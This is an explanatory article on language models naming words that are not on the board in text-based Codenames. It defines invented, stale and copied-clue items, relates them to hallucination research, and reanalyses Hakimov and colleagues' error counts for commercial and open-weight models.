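# Invented board items: when language models choose words or pieces that are not in the given list

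## The game, the list and what counts as an invented item

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People often ask such a program to choose from a closed list, such as twenty categories for a customer's complaint or the legal moves in a game. The answer is usually on the list, but occasionally the model gives an invented item, which has the same form as a valid choice but isn't on the list. The clearest counts of invented items come from the word game Codenames, where the list is a board of 25 words and software checks every answer against it.

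In a simple case from a game logged on 4 August 2025, one player was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Its board read: apple, stage, cushion, room, tax, rod, edge, roll, spoon, paper, light, cart, design, summer, floor, poison, bridge, idea, rhythm, rain, circle, lift, flight, drawer, price. Its teammate, also a language model, had sent the clue "fruit" with the number 2, meaning that two of these words relate to fruit. The model first answered "apple" and "spoon". The game program accepted "apple", which was correct, showed the board again and asked for the next word. The model then wrote that the second fruit word after apple would be orange, and guessed "orange". Apple was the only fruit on the board, and the prompt had allowed the model to pass.

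### Codenames at the table and in text

According to the rules summarised on the official Codenames site, two teams face 25 cards, each with a single word on it. Each team has a spymaster, and the two spymasters share a key card that shows which words belong to each team, which belong to innocent bystanders and which one hides the assassin. The other players, the field operatives, see only the words. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) describes the standard layout, in which the starting team has nine words, the other team has eight, seven belong to bystanders and one hides the assassin.

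Spymasters take turns giving a clue of one word and a number. "Star: 3" means that three of the team's cards relate to stars. The clue may not be a word on the board or derive from one. The operatives then pick cards one at a time. If a card belongs to their team, they may continue. A neutral card or one of the other team's ends the turn, and the assassin immediately loses them the game. They may make one more guess than the number in the clue, which lets them try for words they missed on earlier turns, according to the Codenames app's *Rules and clues*. The first team to find all its words wins.

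People playing at a table can only pick cards that are on it. Spymasters using the app are also limited to the words on the board, because they type a clue and then tap the words it refers to. In an ordinary text version of the game, a language model writes its choices and can write any word. The only restriction to the 25 words on the board is an instruction in the prompt.

Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, built such a version. A language model plays each role on one team, and the other team is a simple script that by default uncovers one of its own words every turn. The spymaster's prompt contains four lists (own words, opponent's words, neutral words and assassin words), and the model must reply with two lines, one starting with "CLUE:" and one with "TARGETS:". Unlike a human spymaster, the model has to write down its targets,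 so the program can also check them, though it does not show them to the teammate. The field operative's first prompt barely describes a game. The operative must reply with "GUESS:" followed by a comma-separated list of the words from the given list that best relate to the clue, up to a stated number, and no other text. It therefore gives all its guesses at once and has no extra guess. From the second turn on, the prompts include the remaining words and a notice that the lists have lost some words since the previous request.

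A referee program, which Hakimov and colleagues call the GameMaster, mediates between the two players. It writes the prompts, checks each answer against the required format and the board, and passes on what the other player may see. Whoever writes the referee decides how it handles an illegal answer. The GameMaster aborts the game, while the referee that Stephenson and colleagues wrote prompts the model again. If a field operative fails ten times in a row, that referee picks one of the remaining words at random.

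Hakimov and colleagues tested fourteen models from 2024 and early 2025 on their version of the game. Some were open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others were commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose makers keep the parameters and sell access through a service. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, can be either commercial, like o3-mini, or open-weight, like Deepseek-r1.

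### The definition and its hard cases

Let *S* be the set of words on the board at the moment the model answers, and *G* the set of words it chooses. The off-list outputs are the members of *G* that are not in *S*, or in the notation of set theory

*G* \ *S* = { *w* ∈ *G* : *w* ∉ *S* }.

When the model in the fruit game made its second guess, *S* contained the 24 words other than "apple" and *G* contained only "orange", so *G* \ *S* was { orange }. *G* is a field operative's list of guesses or a spymaster's list of targets. A spymaster who targets one of the opponent's words has made a bad mistake, but the output is not off-list because the word is in *S*. The test requires no knowledge of fruit or the rest of the world, which is one way this error differs from a false statement of fact.

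A word outside *S* is not necessarily invented, because *S* shrinks as the game goes on and a word can get into an answer in several ways. The table uses the fruit board after the correct guess of "apple". The model wrote "spoon" and "orange"; the other answers are illustrations.

| Answer | On the board at the start? | On the board now? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoon | yes | yes | legal guess, right or wrong |
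| orange | no | no | invented item |
| apple | yes | no | stale item |
| fruit | no | no | clue copied as a guess |
| spoons, cusion | no | no | variant or misspelling of a board word |
| "there is no other fruit here" | no | no | comment that a program may read as a guess |

A stale item was a legal choice earlier in the same game, and in many set-ups it is still in the model's context. The notice that Hakimov and colleagues put into their later prompts compares the new list with "previous requests", which makes sense only if the old lists remain in the conversation. The program in the fruit game kept "apple" on the printed board, with a letter beside it to show that it was out of play. A model that guesses "apple" again has failed to track what happened to a real word, rather than inventing one. *game mechanics*, the documentation of a Codenames program written for language models, describes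 one message for a word that is not on the board and another for a word already revealed. The program's record of each turn can also hold the invalid word and the reason for rejecting it, so errors can be sorted into kinds afterwards, which a bare tally of invalid guesses would not allow.

A field operative that answers "fruit" to the clue "fruit" has copied a word from its prompt, but the guess is still off-list because a legal clue is never a word on the current board. Hakimov and colleagues count such guesses separately from guesses that do not exist on the board. A guess can be both a copied clue and a stale item, meaning a word that has already left the board. The referee of Stephenson and colleagues compares a clue only with the words still available, so a spymaster could legally reuse such a word as a clue, and the operative could then repeat it.

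Variants of a listed word are harder to judge. A person refereeing the game would accept "spoons" for "spoon", but a program that compares letter by letter would not. The program described in *game mechanics* converts words to lowercase before looking them up, so it accepts "Spoon" but still rejects "spoons". Looser matching can confuse different words. The fruit board has both "light" and "flight", which are one letter apart, and a rule that forgives one missing letter would also accept an invented "rice" as a guess of "price". People who write referee programs have the same difficulty with clues. Stephenson and colleagues regard what counts as a derivative of a board word as subjective, and they settled for barring any clue that contains a board word or is part of one. The Codenames app blocks clues that are slightly different forms of a word in the grid, and its makers ask players to report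 the forms it misses. A plain plural or a typo is not an invention, because the model picked a listed item and wrote it incorrectly. If the variant is a word in its own right, like "rice", spelling alone can't show whether the model invented it, and one has to look at the clue.

A program that extracts a model's guesses can mistake a comment for a guess. This happened in one game in Hakimov and colleagues, where the clue was "hand" and the spymaster had listed five targets. Llama-3.3-70B answered in a single line separated by commas. It guessed "glove", remarked that "hand is not in the list but related words are", and then guessed "lap", "band", "card" and "racket". Splitting the line at the commas gave six items, and the GameMaster aborted the game because the limit was five. All five guesses were board words, though "lap" was one of that board's five assassin words, so the game would have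 been lost anyway. The comment matches nothing on the board, so a mechanical reading of the definition would put it in *G* \ *S*, even though the model did not offer it as a choice and was right that "hand" was not in the list. The model did break the rule against extra text. For the definition to work, *G* has to contain what the model put forward as its choice, which is not always what the program extracted.

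Strictly defined, an invented item is a word that the model offers as a choice or target, was never on the board, and is neither the clue nor a recognisable form of a board word. "Orange" meets this definition, but the cases in the last four rows of the table do not.

Inventing an item is different from guessing wrong. In one game on a board of abstract words, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles for its team. As spymaster, it gave the clue "philosophy" for "existentialism" and "probability". As field operative, it guessed "existentialism" and "materialism". "Materialism" was on the board as a neutral word, so the guess was reasonable but gained the team nothing. The team still won. Codenames has a penalty for this mistake because people often make it, but the printed game doesn't need one for naming a card that does not exist.

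### Per word, per output, per game

The same game shows why an error rate means little without its denominator. Claude won in seven turns. Each turn has one answer from the spymaster and one from the field operative, so the program checked 14 outputs. These contained 13 targets and 10 guesses, and all 23 choices were on the board. If the last guess had been an invented word instead of "imposition", that one error would have affected about 4% of choices (1 in 23), 7% of outputs (1 in 14), 10% of guesses (1 in 10), 14% of turns (1 in 7) and 100% of games (1 in 1).

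Over many games the figures are tied together by a short calculation. If each output has the same chance *p* of containing an off-list word, and the errors are independent of each other, then a game of *n* outputs stays clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 14, this is 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13%. A 5% chance per output spoils about half of all games. To keep spoiled games to 1%, a model could use an off-list word in only about one output in 1,400. If the 1% error rate applies to each word rather than each output, the chance of at least one error across the 23 choices in Claude's game is 21%.

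The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is probably not quite true. Stephenson and colleagues saw field operatives very occasionally fall into a loop of repeating answers that were not on the board, which suggests that errors can cluster. Clustering lowers the share of games with an error. At an average of 1% per output, a game of 14 outputs has an average of 0.14 errors. If no two errors ever fall in the same game, 14% of games contain an error; if errors always come fourteen at a time, 1% do. The formula's 13% is therefore close to the worst case. When a referee aborts the game at the first error, any such clustering is hidden because the model gives no further answers.

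Game length also affects the per-game figure. Against the default opponent in Hakimov and colleagues, which has eight words and uncovers one each turn, a game can last at most eight turns, or 16 outputs. A spymaster who hints at one word at a time will come nearer to that limit than one who hints at several, and its team will face more checks, so two models with the same error rate per output can have different shares of aborted games. The value of *p* can also change during a game. A stale item is impossible when the first turn begins because no word has left the board, but each later turn leaves more removed words to name by mistake and fewer legal ones to choose from.

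## How an invented board word differs from a false statement of fact

When a field operative guesses a word that isn't on the board, Hakimov and colleagues record the guess as "hallucinated". Researchers use the same term when a model gets someone's birthday wrong. Checking a birthday requires a record from outside the conversation, but a guess can be checked against the board alone, which is in the model's prompt. Most of the theory of hallucination deals with errors like the wrong birthday, and only part of it applies to invented board words.

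### What researchers mean by hallucination

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into two kinds. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the material the user supplied, or the model's own reasoning. Later surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keep this division.

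The older terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination" come from research on summarising and translating texts. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, and an extrinsic one adds something the source can't confirm. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still defines them this way. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed both definitions. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or isn't supported by it.

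Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong about the world but consistent with its training data, so they don't count this as a hallucination. Suppose instead that the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document, so they count it as a hallucination.

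The same output can therefore be classified differently. A true detail that appears in a summary but not in the article is extrinsic by the older definition and intrinsic by that of Bang and colleagues. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across such benchmarks partly means comparing their definitions. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects to the division between faithfulness and factuality because it confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it.

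Some of these disagreements disappear for a board because it lists every legal choice. Offering an unlisted word such as "orange" as a choice therefore contradicts the board, whereas a detail added to a summary of an article may be unsupported without contradicting anything, since the article leaves out many true things about its subject. An invented item is a faithfulness error, and it is intrinsic under either definition. It needn't involve a false belief about the world, since an orange is a fruit.

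### Why models state false facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute factual errors to how developers train and test models. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, so a model can learn it. No pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date often enough can only guess. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

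They derive this from a link between generating answers and classifying them. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. Now build a test in which half the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. The language model can serve as a classifier for this test: it accepts a text if it would generate that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test examples it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

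err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the training distribution gives them. It is usually small after pretraining.

The proof treats accepted and rejected errors separately. Each wrongly accepted error adds 1/(2|*E*|) to err_iiv, but the model generates it with more than twice that probability. The wrongly rejected valid texts make up some share of the training distribution, and the model's total probability for all rejected texts must be within δ of that share. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the formula.

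A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones misclassifies up to half the test items, and the formula then gives an error rate close to 100%. In the version for prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

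In this account, errors can come from a model being poorly suited to a task as well as from arbitrary facts. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. Kalai and colleagues think the task is hard partly because models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of single letters. They list as other causes problems that are too hard to compute, prompts unlike anything in the training data, and falsehoods in that data.

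Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests undermine this effort. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

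An experiment in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), supports the point about scoring. Four commercial models answered factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so the models would have ranked higher on an ordinary leaderboard without it. Once the prompt stated a penalty for errors and the scoring applied it, the method improved the models' scores.

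### How much of this applies to a board

Ignorance of the world seems unable to explain a guess like "orange". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The full list of legal choices is in the prompt.
2. Reading the list is enough to decide whether a word is on it.
3. Therefore a model needs no knowledge of the world to avoid unlisted words, and missing knowledge can't explain why it names one.

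An invented board word and a false statement of fact can both be seen as items from outside a set. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the set the training documents come from, so a false statement falls outside that set. However, the model trains on only a sample of that set, whereas it is given the whole board.

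The formula holds for boards too, but it predicts little about them, because a model's errors cluster around the clue while the test draws wrong answers evenly from all the unlisted words. Suppose that 24 words are legal, that another 10,000 nouns are plausible but unlisted, and that half the time a model answers the clue "fruit" with one of twenty unlisted fruits. Nearly all of the 10,000 nouns are words like "tractor" that the model would never guess for "fruit". If the model's only mistake on the test is to accept the twenty fruits, 2 · err_iiv is 0.2%. Subtracting 24/10,000, or 0.24%, gives a lower bound on the error rate that is below zero, even though half the model's answers are errors.

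The reward for guessing doesn't explain much either. A guessed birthday might be right and earn a point, but an unlisted word can't belong to the team, so a model guessing for points would pick a word from the board. Training could still instil a broader habit of giving some fitting answer instead of declining, which might produce "orange" when no listed word fits. The experiments of Kalai and colleagues use factual questions, so they don't show whether this happens. The letter-counting error is a closer parallel, because there too the prompt contains everything the model needs to answer correctly.

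#### Long lists

The second premise is true of the task, but some models misread what they are given. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) asked models about small grid-shaped worlds, chess positions and records of computer sessions, for which software can determine every correct answer. On questions about what the grid description directly showed, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.4% of the time, GPT-4o 10.0% and the small GPT-4o-mini 34.9%. These questions include counts and positions, which are harder than looking for a word. Strong models were almost always right when asked only whether an object was present.

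Longer text is harder to read, and the session records were between 30,000 and 60,000 characters long. On questions about values shown directly in the records, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning 18.1% and GPT-4o 35.2%. Liu and colleagues kept only questions rated as difficult and gave reasoning models far more room to work than the others, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the two groups.

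The fruit board, by contrast, takes fewer than 200 characters. Length could explain misreading in a product catalogue, but it is unlikely to explain an error on 25 words. Length can also make the first premise false, because a long list may not all be in the prompt. Liu and colleagues, for example, cut out the middle of any record longer than 60,000 characters.

#### Lists that change each turn

Models often lose track of things that change. In one chess task, Liu and colleagues removed the board and had models follow a long series of moves. GPT-5.5 made no errors when it could reason first, but without reasoning it got 85.4% of the questions wrong. In a grid world where a river moved objects, models relied on an outdated notice instead of working out where the objects had moved.

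Codenames is easier in this respect if the program prints the remaining words every turn, as Hakimov and colleagues' program does, because the model only has to use the newest copy of the board instead of reconstructing it. If it uses an old copy by mistake, it may guess a word that is no longer on the board. No copy of the fruit board contained "orange", so the model can't have got the word by confusing copies.

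#### Prompts that require a guess

After the first turn, Hakimov and colleagues ask the field operative for "at least 1" word. This may push a model to answer when nothing fits well, but it never requires a word that isn't on the board, because some listed word is always the closest match to the clue. By contrast, no legal answer could satisfy a prompt that demanded exactly two fruits from the fruit board.

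The model in the fruit game could have passed, but the clue's number may have misled it by implying that the board held a second fruit. Liu and colleagues found that models often rely on a written notice over what they can observe directly. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice in its prompt and 28.4% of the time without it. A model could therefore read the board correctly and still act on the clue's number.

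After these tests, the argument holds only in a limited form. If the whole list is in the prompt, missing knowledge of the world cannot explain an invented word. The model may still have misread the list or given the clue more weight than the board.

### Checking, searching, abstaining and confidence

The table compares an invented board word with a wrong birthday.

| | Wrong birthday | Invented board word |
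|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | a record of the person's birth | the current list in the prompt |
| How to check it | find a reliable record | compare the word with the list |
| Does retrieval help? | yes, if a search finds the date | no, the model already has the list |
| Does abstaining help? | yes, but the question stays unanswered | yes, but so does choosing any listed word |
| What confidence should measure | the chance that the date is right | the chance that the word is on the board and belongs to the team |

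Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that it changes what the model can see, so it helps most when the truth is in an outside document. Kalai and colleagues likewise doubt that searching would fix an error like miscounting letters. A field operative already has the complete board, so looking up "fruit" in an encyclopedia would only give it more fruits that aren't on the board.

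A model can avoid both inventing a board word and stating a false fact by abstaining. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. Bang and colleagues note that abstaining adds nothing to what a model knows. A field operative with no idea what the clue means can also avoid inventing a word by choosing a listed one at random, whereas a randomly guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

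A model's confidence is harder to interpret when it picks a word from a board than when it states a fact. If a model is well calibrated, the dates it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A guess in Codenames has to fit the clue, be on the board and belong to the team. If "orange" is not on the board, it cannot be correct, but a model may still give it a high probability because it fits the clue "fruit" so well. Telling the model to answer only when it is 90% sure would not help if its confidence reflected only how well the word fitted the clue.

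### Hallucination or failure to follow instructions?

An invented word also breaks the instruction to choose from the list. Hakimov and colleagues label such a guess as hallucinated, but they also say that the one model that never had a game aborted made no instruction-following errors.

Broad definitions of hallucination cover invented board words as well as false statements of fact. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts any response that fails to follow the user's instructions as a faithfulness hallucination. *HAD* (2025) treats outputs that miss a stated requirement as a separate category of hallucination, which it attributes to a failure to follow instructions rather than to a contradiction in content.

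Liu and colleagues' unified definition of hallucination is narrower. An evaluator must first specify what counts as true, what the model can see and which source prevails if sources conflict. A model hallucinates if its output implies a claim that is false by that standard. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to click "Submit" on a web page that has only the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and the program tries to click a Submit button anyway. They call this a hallucination because the click implies that the button exists. If a program represents the page correctly but ignores the goal, they call the failure an instruction-following error.

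*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also counts clicking a non-existent button as a hallucination, but extends the term to actions that violate the task's instructions. It separates hallucinated actions from other wrong ones, such as opening the wrong page because the program lacks information about the software. Its examples of hallucination include clicking "339" when the button's identifier is "a339", which would be like misspelling a word on a Codenames board.

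Guessing "orange" could be called a hallucination because a guess in this game normally implies that the word is available, just as clicking a button implies that the button exists. But a bare guess contains no statement about the board, and the model may have treated the prompt as a request for words related to "fruit" and neglected the restriction to the list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the evaluation decides which claims an output makes. Even the birthday example can be described as both a false statement and a failure to follow instructions, since DeepSeek-V3 gave false dates after being told to answer only if it knew.

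Under the narrow definition, the answer depends on whether the model represents "orange" as being on the board. To test this, an experimenter could copy the conversation up to the guess and ask in the copy whether "orange" is on the current list. A yes would suggest hallucination, while a no would suggest that the model neglected an instruction. The experimenter would also have to ask about listed words and other unlisted fruits, in case the model answers yes to everything. Because the question could direct the model back to the list, a no wouldn't prove that the model represented the board correctly when it guessed.

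A second experiment could change one part of the prompt at a time. If stating the rule more forcefully reduced invented words, the more likely cause would be neglect of the instruction; if printing the board more clearly reduced them, it would be misreading. Measuring how a model copies words from its prompt and associates them with the clue could provide evidence that doesn't depend on its answers.

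*HalluWorld* (Liu and colleagues) suggests that misreading may be a likelier cause of invented board words in some models than in others. The strongest models almost always recognise whether an object is present in a short description, so they are unlikely to invent a word because they misread a board of 25. Misreading is a more plausible cause for a small model like Qwen2.5-7B, the one in the fruit game. *HalluWorld* did not test that model, but the larger Qwen-3-30B gave wrong answers to 22.4% of the questions about directly shown parts of the grid worlds.

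## The Codenames experiment that counted invented words

The fullest count of invented words in actual play comes from a Codenames experiment that Hakimov and colleagues presented at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025. It provides more direct evidence than tests of how well models read their prompts, which can only suggest which models will invent a board word. Fourteen models each played 130 games, and a referee program called the GameMaster aborted a game at the first broken rule and recorded the reason. Invented words ended 2.7% of the games played by four commercial models and 7.8% of those played by nine open-weight models. The fourteenth model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, is hard to place in either group. The two groups' rates overlap, and most of the commercial models' lead at the game has causes other than invented words.

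### The boards, the opponent and the prompts

The 130 boards come in thirteen sets of ten. Each set changes one feature of the game and leaves the others at their default.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Assassin words | none, or five |
| Categories such as fish or furniture | each category belongs to one team, or its words are spread over all groups |
| Words the opponent uncovers per turn | none, one or two |
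| Frequency of the words | 250 rarest or 250 commonest nouns in a collection of American film subtitles |
| Meanings of each word | one, or several |
| Concreteness | concrete words, or abstract ones |

The opponent is a script that never guesses wrong. Hakimov and colleagues chose it because a second language model might play differently each time, which would make the results harder to compare. The model being tested plays both the spymaster and the field operative, so it always guesses from its own clues.

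The researchers set the temperature to 0. At this setting, a model writes the piece of text it rates most probable at each step, while at higher settings it draws at random from several likely ones, so an invented word here is hard to attribute to an unlucky draw. But each model played each board only once, so the results don't show how much its answers would vary between attempts.

The spymaster is prompted to give a clue that relates to some of the team's words "from the list below" and is not "one of the words in the lists". The field operative is prompted to choose words "from the following list" that best relate to the clue. The spymaster's prompt includes the rule that guessing an assassin word loses the game, but neither prompt mentions that naming an unlisted word ends it.

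The required format may also encourage invented targets, because the spymaster has to write the clue before the targets. A model that has written "fruit" may add a fruit that isn't on the board, because the word fits the clue. Reversing the order would be an easy way to test this, but Hakimov and colleagues didn't try it.

A model could keep to the list and still play Codenames badly. OpenAI's o3-mini was the only model that never broke a rule, but it won 49.2% of its games. On one board with five assassin words, it gave the clue "black" and listed all nine of its team's words as targets. As field operative, it then guessed nine words, including two assassins. The answer was legal because all nine words were on the board, but guessing an assassin lost the game immediately.

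DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, won 53.2% of the games it completed, the highest rate of any model. Hakimov and colleagues compared seven high-performing models in detail. Only R1 won any games against the opponent that uncovers two words per turn. All seven won every game they completed on the boards where each category belonged to one team.

### Invented targets and invented guesses

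Hakimov and colleagues apply the label "hallucinated" to both the spymaster's targets and the field operative's guesses. The table gives both counts and orders the models by their combined total. The percentages and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Type | Invented targets | Invented guesses | Games ended by either, of 130 | Clue copied as guess | All aborted games |
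|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | commercial, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | commercial | 1 | 0 | 1 (0.8%) | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | open | 2 | 2 | 4 (3.1%) | 7 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 2 | 2 | 4 (3.1%) | 13 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | commercial | 2 | 3 | 5 (3.8%) | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | commercial | 3 | 5 | 8 (6.2%) | 0 | 8 |
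| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 3 | 7 | 10 (7.7%) | 28 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open | 5 | 6 | 11 (8.5%) | 21 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 6 | 6 | 12 (9.2%) | 2 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | open | 10 | 2 | 12 (9.2%) | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | open | 10 | 7 | 17 (13.1%) | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen-Max | disputed | 12 | 8 | 20 (15.4%) | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen2-72B | open | 9 | 12 | 21 (16.2%) | 30 | 54 |

The counts for the two kinds of error add up to a number of games only if no game contributes more than one error. The abort rule implies this, and the published figures are consistent with it because no model has more recorded errors than aborted games. Across all fourteen models, the two kinds of error cover 347 of 367 aborted games, and the other 20 have no published explanation.

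A fifteenth model, Qwen2.5-7B, appears in the error counts but not in the ranking. It invented 5 targets and 10 guesses in this experiment, so the small model's guess of "orange" for the clue "fruit" in a separate game was probably not a one-off. The group rates below exclude this model because its share of completed games is missing.

Hakimov and colleagues don't say whether "hallucinated" includes words that have already left the board, or how they treat misspelled board words. The counts could therefore include some of both, as well as invented words.

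The two roles made the error about equally often, with 65 invented targets from spymasters and 60 invented guesses from field operatives in the table. The spymaster's prompt sorts the words by team and it can choose its own clue, which may make its job easier. But the field operative has fewer chances to make an error, because the game ends before it sees the clue if the spymaster invents a target. Some models did much worse in one role than the other. Llama-3.1-405B invented ten targets and two guesses, while the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B invented three targets and seven guesses.

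These rates are per game, and a game contains many answers. The average number of answers isn't published, but if it were ten, a 7.8% chance of an invented word per game would mean about 0.8% per answer, and 2.7% would mean about 0.3%.

#### Where Claude's errors fell

The error counts are not broken down by type of board, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the breakdown can be worked out from the win rates. Invented words caused all eight of its aborted games. Against the opponent that uncovers nothing, Claude won 57.1% of its completed games. The set has ten boards, so it must have won four of seven completed games, with the other three aborted. The same reasoning puts two aborted games on the boards without an assassin, two on the boards of words with several meanings, and one on the boards of common words, which is the only split that fits all the figures.

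Five of the eight games thus come from two of the thirteen sets. Games in both sets are likely to last longer than usual, because an opponent that uncovers nothing cannot win the race and a board without an assassin removes the risk of sudden defeat. Longer games give a model more chances to make errors. However, this pattern was found after the fact in only eight games, and the GPT-4o results support it only weakly. Three of GPT-4o's eight aborted games came from the same two sets, but it is unknown which of its aborted games involved an invented word.

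### Do commercial models invent fewer words?

Hakimov and colleagues conclude that commercial models do better partly because they hallucinate less. They also credit these models with fewer failures to follow instructions and better pragmatic reasoning, here meaning the ability to work out what a teammate intends. They don't total the errors by group, so the following rates are new calculations from their counts.

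o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are clearly commercial. Invented words ended 14 of their 520 games, or 2.7%. The nine models that are clearly open-weight lost 91 of 1,170 games this way, or 7.8%.

Qwen-Max lost 20 of 130 games. Hakimov and colleagues list it with the open-weight models when describing the experiment but call it commercial in their discussion. Commercial is the better label, because Alibaba launched the model as a paid service without publishing its parameters. Counting it as commercial raises that group's total to 34 of 650 games, or 5.2%, and roughly halves the difference between the groups. Counting it as open-weight raises the open-weight total to 111 of 1,300 games, or 8.5%.

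The choice of which errors to count affects the results even more than the choice of group. A copied clue is also a word not on the board, and the nine open-weight models produced one in 120 of their 1,170 games. Including these games raises the open-weight rate from 7.8% to 18.0% (211 games), while the rate for the four commercial models stays at 2.7% because they never copied a clue. The open-weight rate is then almost seven times the commercial rate, compared with about three times when only invented words count.

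A copied clue probably has a different cause from an invented word. The prompt asks which words are most closely associated with the clue, and the closest word to "fruit" is "fruit" itself. Hakimov and colleagues interpret copying the clue as a lack of pragmatic reasoning. The model could also have answered the question about association and ignored the list, in which case the two errors would be related.

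#### How much of the lead comes from invented words

The next table shows why the GameMaster aborted games in each group.

| | Four commercial models | Nine open-weight models | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 520 | 1,170 | 130 |
| Invented word | 14 | 91 | 20 |
| Clue copied as guess | 0 | 120 | 15 |
| Wrong number of guesses | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Other or unexplained | 3 | 56 | 4 |
| All aborted games | 21 (4.0%) | 307 (26.2%) | 39 (30.0%) |

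The share of games aborted was 22 percentage points higher for the open-weight models than for the commercial ones. Invented words account for about 5 of those points and copied clues for about 10. The commercial models had few aborted games, but invented words caused two thirds of them.

Aborted games count as not won, so invented words can lower a model's win rate. The commercial models won 44.8% of their games and the open-weight models 29.0%, a gap of about 16 points. If each game that ended with an invented word had continued, and the model had won it as often as it won the games it completed, the gap would shrink only to about 14 points. If the same were true of every aborted game, whatever the reason, the gap would be about 8 points.

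This estimate is rough, since a model that has just invented a word may be in a harder position than usual. Still, it suggests that inventing fewer words explains about a tenth of the commercial lead. Breaking fewer rules of any kind explains about half, and the rest comes from better play in the games that both groups finished. Hakimov and colleagues are right about the direction of the effect, but invented words contribute little to the lead.

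### What else differs between the groups

In the table of individual models, some open models invented words in fewer games than some commercial ones. DeepSeek-R1 never invented a word. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models each did so in four games, compared with five for GPT-4o and eight for Claude. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Comparing each of the four commercial models with each of the nine open-weight ones gives 36 pairs. The open-weight model invented words in more games in 28 pairs, in fewer games in seven, and in the same number in one. If the label "commercial" were assigned at random to four of these thirteen models, those four would do at least this well about 5% of the time. Counting Qwen-Max as a fifth commercial model raises the figure to roughly 20%. This test overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the models as independent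 when several come from the same maker.

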